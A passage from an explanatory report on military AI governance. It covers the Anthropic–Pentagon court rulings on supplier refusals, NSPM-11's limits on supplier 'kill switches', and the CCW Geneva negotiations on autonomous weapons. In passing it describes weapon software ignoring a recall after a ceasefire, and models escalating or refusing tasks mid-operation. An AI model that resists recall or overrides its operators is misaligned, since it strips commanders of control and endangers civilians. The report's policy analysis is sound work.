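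Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva reports that, in her view, a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose a risk for which the law allows blacklisting. She distinguished a supplier that states its limits before a sale from one that secretly builds in a weakness. The majority was more concerned that, in either case, the software might refuse a task when a soldier is using it.

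The two rulings don't conflict. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco findings, because the law before them did not require Anthropic to have a bad motive. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own work but doesn't bar other government agencies from using it. Press Rundown reports that the panel delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. Neither ruling settled whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

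### The terms for other suppliers

After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to other companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. NSPM-11 now sets general terms for all of them, whatever wording each has negotiated. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency may grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

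The memorandum also directs agencies to quickly adopt models from several suppliers. This makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company and weakens that company's ability to impose limits. If four companies offer similar models and three accept the government's terms, the fourth can keep its own model out of a weapon, but the Pentagon can still build the weapon with another company's model.

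### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability and reliability in war. Voters choose the president, Congress can question commanders, and courts can try soldiers, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. If each of five suppliers wrote its own rules, officers using all five models would have to remember which one would refuse which task. A company could also change its rules during a war, under pressure from its staff, investors or a foreign customer, leaving soldiers unsure whether a tool they had planned around would work.

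Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer is entitled to say what its product cannot safely do. A company that makes aircraft engines can refuse to certify them above a certain temperature, even if the air force urgently wants to fly. The developer has also seen failures in its own tests that a buyer may not know about. And because the law doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, requiring only that use be "lawful" would leave the decision to the Pentagon. The GAO found that the Pentagon had too few of the staff who promote its own principles.

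The engine comparison works well for reliability but less well for Anthropic's wider position. An engineer can measure the temperature at which a turbine blade fails, but whether a person should always decide to kill is a moral and political question, and a company has no special authority to answer it for a country. A company may still decline to take part, just as a buyer may choose another supplier. The judges disagreed on the harder question of whether the government may also blacklist a company that refuses.

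In his part of the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, separates the question of who controls a system after the military has deployed it from the question of what the military may lawfully do with it. The government has the stronger claim to control, because a supplier that can switch off a weapon in battle shares in command without being responsible for the result. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits on lawful use. A law would bind every supplier and every administration until Congress changed it, whereas a contract binds only its parties, and a directive lasts only until officials rewrite it. The Senate committee's draft is a step toward such a law, though it leaves the central phrase about human judgment open to interpretation.

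### Who holds the off switch

NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system without federal knowledge and approval. Nguyen summarises this as "no 'kill switches'". The wording leaves some doubt about whether "without federal knowledge and approval" applies to all of these actions or only to modifications. If it applies to all of them, as Nguyen reads it, a company could keep the ability to shut down its model, provided it needed the government's approval to do so. If it applies only to modifications, the company may not have that ability at all.

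A supplier's switch is different from the abort button on a drone operator's console, which the memorandum leaves alone.

| Way to stop the system | Who can use it | Effect of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Abort one drone's attack | The operator, if the link works | None |
| Switch off the software in a unit | The commander | None |
| Shut down or withdraw a model for every military user | The supplier, if it runs or updates the model | Only with government approval, or not at all |
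| Train the model to refuse certain tasks | The supplier, before delivery | Unclear; a refusal could count as preventing use |

There are good security reasons for removing the supplier's off switch. An enemy who broke into the company's computers could use it to disable American systems on the first day of a war. Even a well-meant shutdown could be dangerous. If a supplier withdrew a model while it was coordinating 50 drones near a city, the drones would all fall back on their stored instructions at once.

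But the supplier may also be the first to discover a fault. Suppose American forces send 100 recall orders a day, and the supplier's engineers find that a recent update makes the model fail to follow one in 50. If the company had its own switch, it could withdraw the update within the hour. Under NSPM-11 it must first convince an official, and each day of delay would mean an average of two failed recalls. The Pentagon could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which emergency repairs a supplier may make, and by keeping someone on duty with the authority and knowledge to approve the rest.

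The last row of the table may be the most relevant to the fear that a system will act against its operators. A supplier that removed all of a model's refusals in order to satisfy the memorandum might also make the model more likely to escalate, as the results for GPT-4-Base suggest. Only the Pentagon would then be able to shut the system down, and a shutdown would be more likely to be needed.

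## The Geneva talks and other international commitments

A Pentagon directive binds only one country's military. Governments have looked for common rules mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. At their 2016 review conference, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

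By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States that acquire such weapons should consider hacking, spoofing and the risk that terrorists will obtain them. The principles also state that policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were a person. They do not specify how much control a person must have over a strike, and states have argued about that ever since.

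### The draft of December 2025

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning that it was to write what a treaty might contain without deciding whether there would be one. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has several clauses that are directly relevant to the loss of human control.

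The firmest of these prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Because the test depends on the circumstances, the same weapon could pass in one place and fail in another. A commander might be able to limit the effects of the radar-hunting munition over open sea but not over an area that includes a village. The clause could also apply to enemy interference. If a drone relies on satellite navigation to stay inside its search area, and its commander knows the enemy is spoofing satellite signals there, she can hardly claim to have limited its effects.

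Most of the other safeguards are measures that states "should" take, such as limiting the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. The draft gives no figures, so one army could limit an operation to 30 minutes and another to 24 hours, and both could say they had complied.

States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Suppose a commander orders a drone to search one valley for radars. It would break this rule if the software found none and sent the drone to the next valley on its own, but probably not if the software only changed the order in which the drone searched parts of the first valley.

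In the ceasefire example at the start, the software ignored a recall and kept to its original task, so the rule on mission parameters would not have helped. The relevant clause requires that people be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

Because of those two words, a weapon that nobody can recall may still comply if it has a timer. This is sensible, since a timer still works when the radio link is jammed. But a timer set for midnight would have let the software attack for two hours after the ceasefire began at ten. A stricter clause would require both a timer and a means of recall wherever a radio link is feasible, and would prevent the targeting software from resetting the timer.

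A larger gap in the draft is that it covers only autonomous weapons. As far as anyone has shown, most of the Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states were flying to places that people had chosen. Such drones do not select targets, so none of these clauses would apply to them, although diversion by jamming and spoofing is one of the best-documented ways armies now lose control of armed drones.

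### What changed in 2026

When the group met in March 2026, more than 40 states supported opening negotiations based on the draft. By the end of the week more than 70 did, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The United States also rejected the term "human control" at that session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That phrase, like a standard that requires only judgment, would permit a weapon that nobody can call back.

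Some delegations objected that concepts such as human control do not appear in the existing law of war. Pakistan replied that the group should ask whether its safeguards would address today's problems, and should not reject a word because older treaties lack it. The ICRC likewise said the text should add specific measures as well as restate existing rules.

According to the ICRC, by July the draft said that autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a requirement that was not in the December version. Roughly, a predictable weapon behaves as its users expect in given conditions, and a reliable one does so consistently. Investigators can reconstruct what a traceable weapon did, and somebody can say why an explainable one chose a particular target.

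The group then removed much of this in its final week. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, according to a machine-made, unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He decided that no paragraph was better than either version. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, as did several other states that afternoon. Chile also complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three qualities, according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

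The group adopted its report by consensus the following night. The official date is 4 September, but the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the report. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, using Human Rights Watch's account and statements by the chair and Türkiye.

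| Provision | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Yes | Kept |
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with international law | Kept, but tied only to the law of war |
| No significant change of mission by the weapon itself | States should ensure it | Apparently kept in some form |
| Limits on area, time and number of engagements | States should set them | Probably kept among the measures for exercising control |
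| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | States should ensure it | Not among the reported deletions |
| Refraining from making or transferring unlawful weapons | Yes | Removed |
| Coverage of design and development | Yes | Removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent; added by July | Removed |

The loss of rules on design and development may matter most for the ability to recall a weapon. A commander cannot add a protected cut-off switch on the morning of an attack, because engineers have to build it in years earlier. A rule on use can still influence engineers indirectly, since an army that may not use a weapon without a cut-off has little reason to buy one. But such a rule takes effect late, when the army has already paid for the weapon.

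Requiring explainability is harder to justify than requiring traceability. If a neural network proves more accurate than a program whose rules people can read, a strict demand for explanations could keep the more accurate weapon out of service. Traceability does not raise this problem, because an army can record what a weapon's sensors detected and which command it received without understanding every calculation in between.

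Part of the idea survived in a weaker form. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held later in September, the chair said the report requires that people "can" understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. He had explained earlier that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could meet this standard by providing a clear manual, even if the officer who launches the weapon has never read it.

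The chair also spoke of "control and human judgment", as Türkiye had on the last day. If the adopted text uses that word order, it avoids the exact phrase the United States rejected in March and leaves some room to argue that the control need not be human.

### "Is capable of"

The report describes an autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of" doing. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said before the report was adopted that he understood those words to mean that a weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals that used those terms and had not adopted them.

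A definition based on purpose, as the American directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons partly is, could leave out the Altius drone described earlier. The chair's reading covers it, even if an army promises to leave the autonomous mode switched off. The disadvantage is that the category may include many drones that pilots steer by hand every day, and one software update could add a whole fleet at once.

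Delegations also asked what counts as a "specific group of targets", because a weapon sent against a group that people have chosen falls outside the definition. The chair said that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of object and the weapon selects which members to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This distinction helps classify Tan's drone swarm, which is sent after tanks that scatter before it arrives. People have chosen the swarm's targets as long as it can recognise the original tanks, but once it can't tell them from other tanks nearby, it is selecting from a class and so counts as autonomous.

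The chair called the paragraph a working characterisation, and the parties can change it later. His explanation is on the record but not part of the text, so a government that dislikes it may give it little weight.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* of 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly asked the parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and gives every member state a vote, went further and approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. According to Anews, the ICRC counted 163 states supporting the call. Such resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate.

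The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. According to HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced diplomats to cancel some formal meetings, and they argued over a few words through the last night. They finished at about 4:45 on Saturday morning.

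Some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of governmental experts will spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

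Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have to produce an instrument, whereas the previous group had to produce only elements of one. They can draft it as a treaty, but a government that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 can oppose it again in 2028, when the parties have to decide on the legal form.

The totals that each side cites measure different things. The 163 states backed a resolution in New York. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding treaty in principle (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 had said they were ready to start negotiating, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Fewer states support the more definite commitments, but those 70 are still a majority of the convention's 128 parties.

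### The case for a treaty

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty with limits that go beyond existing law, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Unlike a tank, a soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering.

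Its proposed clause would ban any autonomous weapon designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The clause would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way.

The ICRC warns that armed groups and police forces might acquire or modify weapons first built for war. A drone that recognises people could be useful to a criminal gang or a government facing street protests, while one that recognises only air-defence radars is of little use to either. The ICRC also notes that human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort.

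A ban on targeting people would prohibit an automatic gun guarding the edge of a base, even inside a fenced strip from which the army had excluded all civilians. A country facing infantry assaults with too few soldiers of its own would be reluctant to give up such a gun. The ban would also still allow attacks that kill people, since a munition that attacks a truck kills the driver. But it would clearly limit the weapons that most depend on interpreting human behaviour, which present machines do badly. The group's adopted report contains no such ban.

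Austria gave a more general reason for a treaty at the preparatory meeting. It said that without common rules, each country will develop its own interpretation of the law and so weaken the law. If two opposing armies both treat a 24-hour search as a feasible precaution, legal advice on both sides does not make the civilians living between them any safer.

### The case for existing law

Russia says that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it has seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It calls human control important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose its own methods of control, according to the United Nations transcript.

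In September, the American delegation took a more technical position, saying that the text must state existing legal principles accurately and make clear when it describes something the law does not require. Countries belong to different treaties, so a sentence that restates one country's obligations may describe an obligation that another does not have. If a non-binding report uses "must" too freely, a court or an enemy government may later cite it as proof of what the law requires.

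The best argument for relying on existing law is that it applies to what an attack does, whatever equipment is used. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a soldier, a mine or a neural network selected the target. Detailed technical rules can become outdated quickly or do harm. For example, a treaty that required every drone to have a radio recall would achieve little under heavy jamming, and hijackers could exploit the recall link.

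This argument is sound, but it leaves open how long a weapon may search and whether it must shut itself down when it loses contact. A commander has to take "feasible" precautions, and her own army decides what is feasible. Each clause in the December draft was meant to settle a practical question like these. A government that already sets time limits and fits self-destruct mechanisms would probably lose little by promising to do so, unless it expects to want a weapon without them.

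Türkiye joined the consensus only after placing a detailed interpretation on the record. It said that the report creates no new legal obligations and that the word "must" refers only to duties each state already has. In its view, the references to control and human judgment set no new standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. It also said that the clause on mission parameters does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within limits that a person has approved. Türkiye added that the report should not affect research or industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. It did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding treaty.

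A Turkish company makes the Kargu-2, so Türkiye has an industry to protect as well as a legal point to make. The legal point is a reasonable one to make about a non-binding report. Türkiye's interpretation does not bind other governments, but any government that later argues that states accepted a new standard of human control in September 2026 will have to explain why Türkiye said the opposite at the meeting and the chair did not contradict it.

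### China's narrow category

China partly agrees with each side. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries that supported new law, but noted that it favoured banning only the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to develop and produce them.

In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend it at any time.

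Of all the positions in Geneva, this comes closest to a ban specifically on rogue weapons. Its main advantage is that such a ban could probably win wide agreement, since commanders don't want weapons they can't stop. But critics usually read the paper as covering only weapons that show all five characteristics, and in that case it would prohibit very little. A munition with an abort command would fall outside the ban, even if jamming made the command useless in most battles. So would a weapon that nobody could stop but that did not learn. If the inability to terminate a weapon were enough by itself, the ban would be a meaningful restriction and might cover some munitions that armies already own.

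### The consensus rule

The CCW's practice allows one determined government to block a decision. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference settled for ten more days of talks.

There is a serious case for the consensus rule, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little if the countries that build them stayed outside. Those countries attend the CCW partly because nobody can outvote them there. If Russia, the United States and China all accept a text, even a thin one, an officer in any of their armies can learn something from it about his own government's position. But the rule also gives the least willing government the most influence over the wording. Austria complained that a few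 delegations had brought fundamental changes to three years' work at the last minute. The Brazilian ambassador, quoted by HeadTopics, described the problem as some countries having the power and others having the majority.

The majority could instead use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol and requires the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference open to all states if a majority of parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties, and 70 have said they are ready to negotiate, though not necessarily against American and Russian wishes. Opponents could still contest a protocol's adoption, because the convention says such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

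Supporters could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The mine treaty gained more than 160 members and made mines disreputable even in some countries that never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably come under similar pressure sooner, because armies expect more from these weapons than they did from mines.

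### Could anyone check?

The December draft did not provide for inspectors. Each state would review its own weapons, investigate its own incidents, and share information about its reviews only if it wished, so other governments would largely have to trust the results.

Inspection would be difficult even if states allowed it. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warhead, but a government could show them one version of a drone's software and load another after they leave. The "is capable of" definition makes inspection harder in one way, because inspectors would have to establish everything a drone could do, not just how the army uses it.

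Some safeguards are easier to check than whether a weapon fits the definition. A state could demonstrate to observers that a munition shuts down after 30 minutes without a radio signal, or that a cut-off circuit is physically separate from the targeting computer. Observers could choose when to run the test and jam the link themselves. The test would cover only that munition, so they would have to trust that the others were built the same way.

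In 2013, the researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep protected records showing human control of each attack. An army could store the full record and give an international body only a "hash" of it, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The body could learn nothing about the attack from the hash. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would hand over the record, and the body would calculate the hash again. Any change to the record, even to one recorded time, would produce a different hash.

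This would prevent an army from rewriting the record after a scandal, but the army could still falsify it beforehand or fail to register the strike. The army would also have to agree to open the file. The Pentagon's plan to hold back its report on the Minab school until after an election suggests how reluctant a government might be to do so, and Türkiye's refusal to share source code shows that some would resist much less intrusive checks.

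### Promises outside Geneva

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Under one clause, states should be able to detect unintended consequences of military AI and respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways.

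The clause is wider than anything in the Geneva draft, because it covers all military AI. It would apply to an agent that sends orders to drones as well as to the drones themselves. It also makes the system's behaviour the reason for switching it off, so operators would not have to work out whether a fault, a hacker or a program resisting recall had caused that behaviour. But someone would have to notice the behaviour in time, and the clause does not require a switch that the software cannot interfere with.

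The declaration has no legal force and no means of enforcement. Within the United States, its practical effect depends on Directive 3000.09, which contains a similar requirement. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to revise that directive. Enthusiasm for such pledges also seems to be fading. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed the agreement that followed, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

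The most notable promise on nuclear weapons came from Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. It was the first such statement that the leaders of the United States and China had made together. The statement is a single sentence in each government's account of the meeting. It defines no terms and includes no procedure for checking compliance. Biden left office two months later, and the statement does not legally bind his successor or Xi.

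Like the Senate committee's proposed ban, it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the advice that leads up to it. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision.
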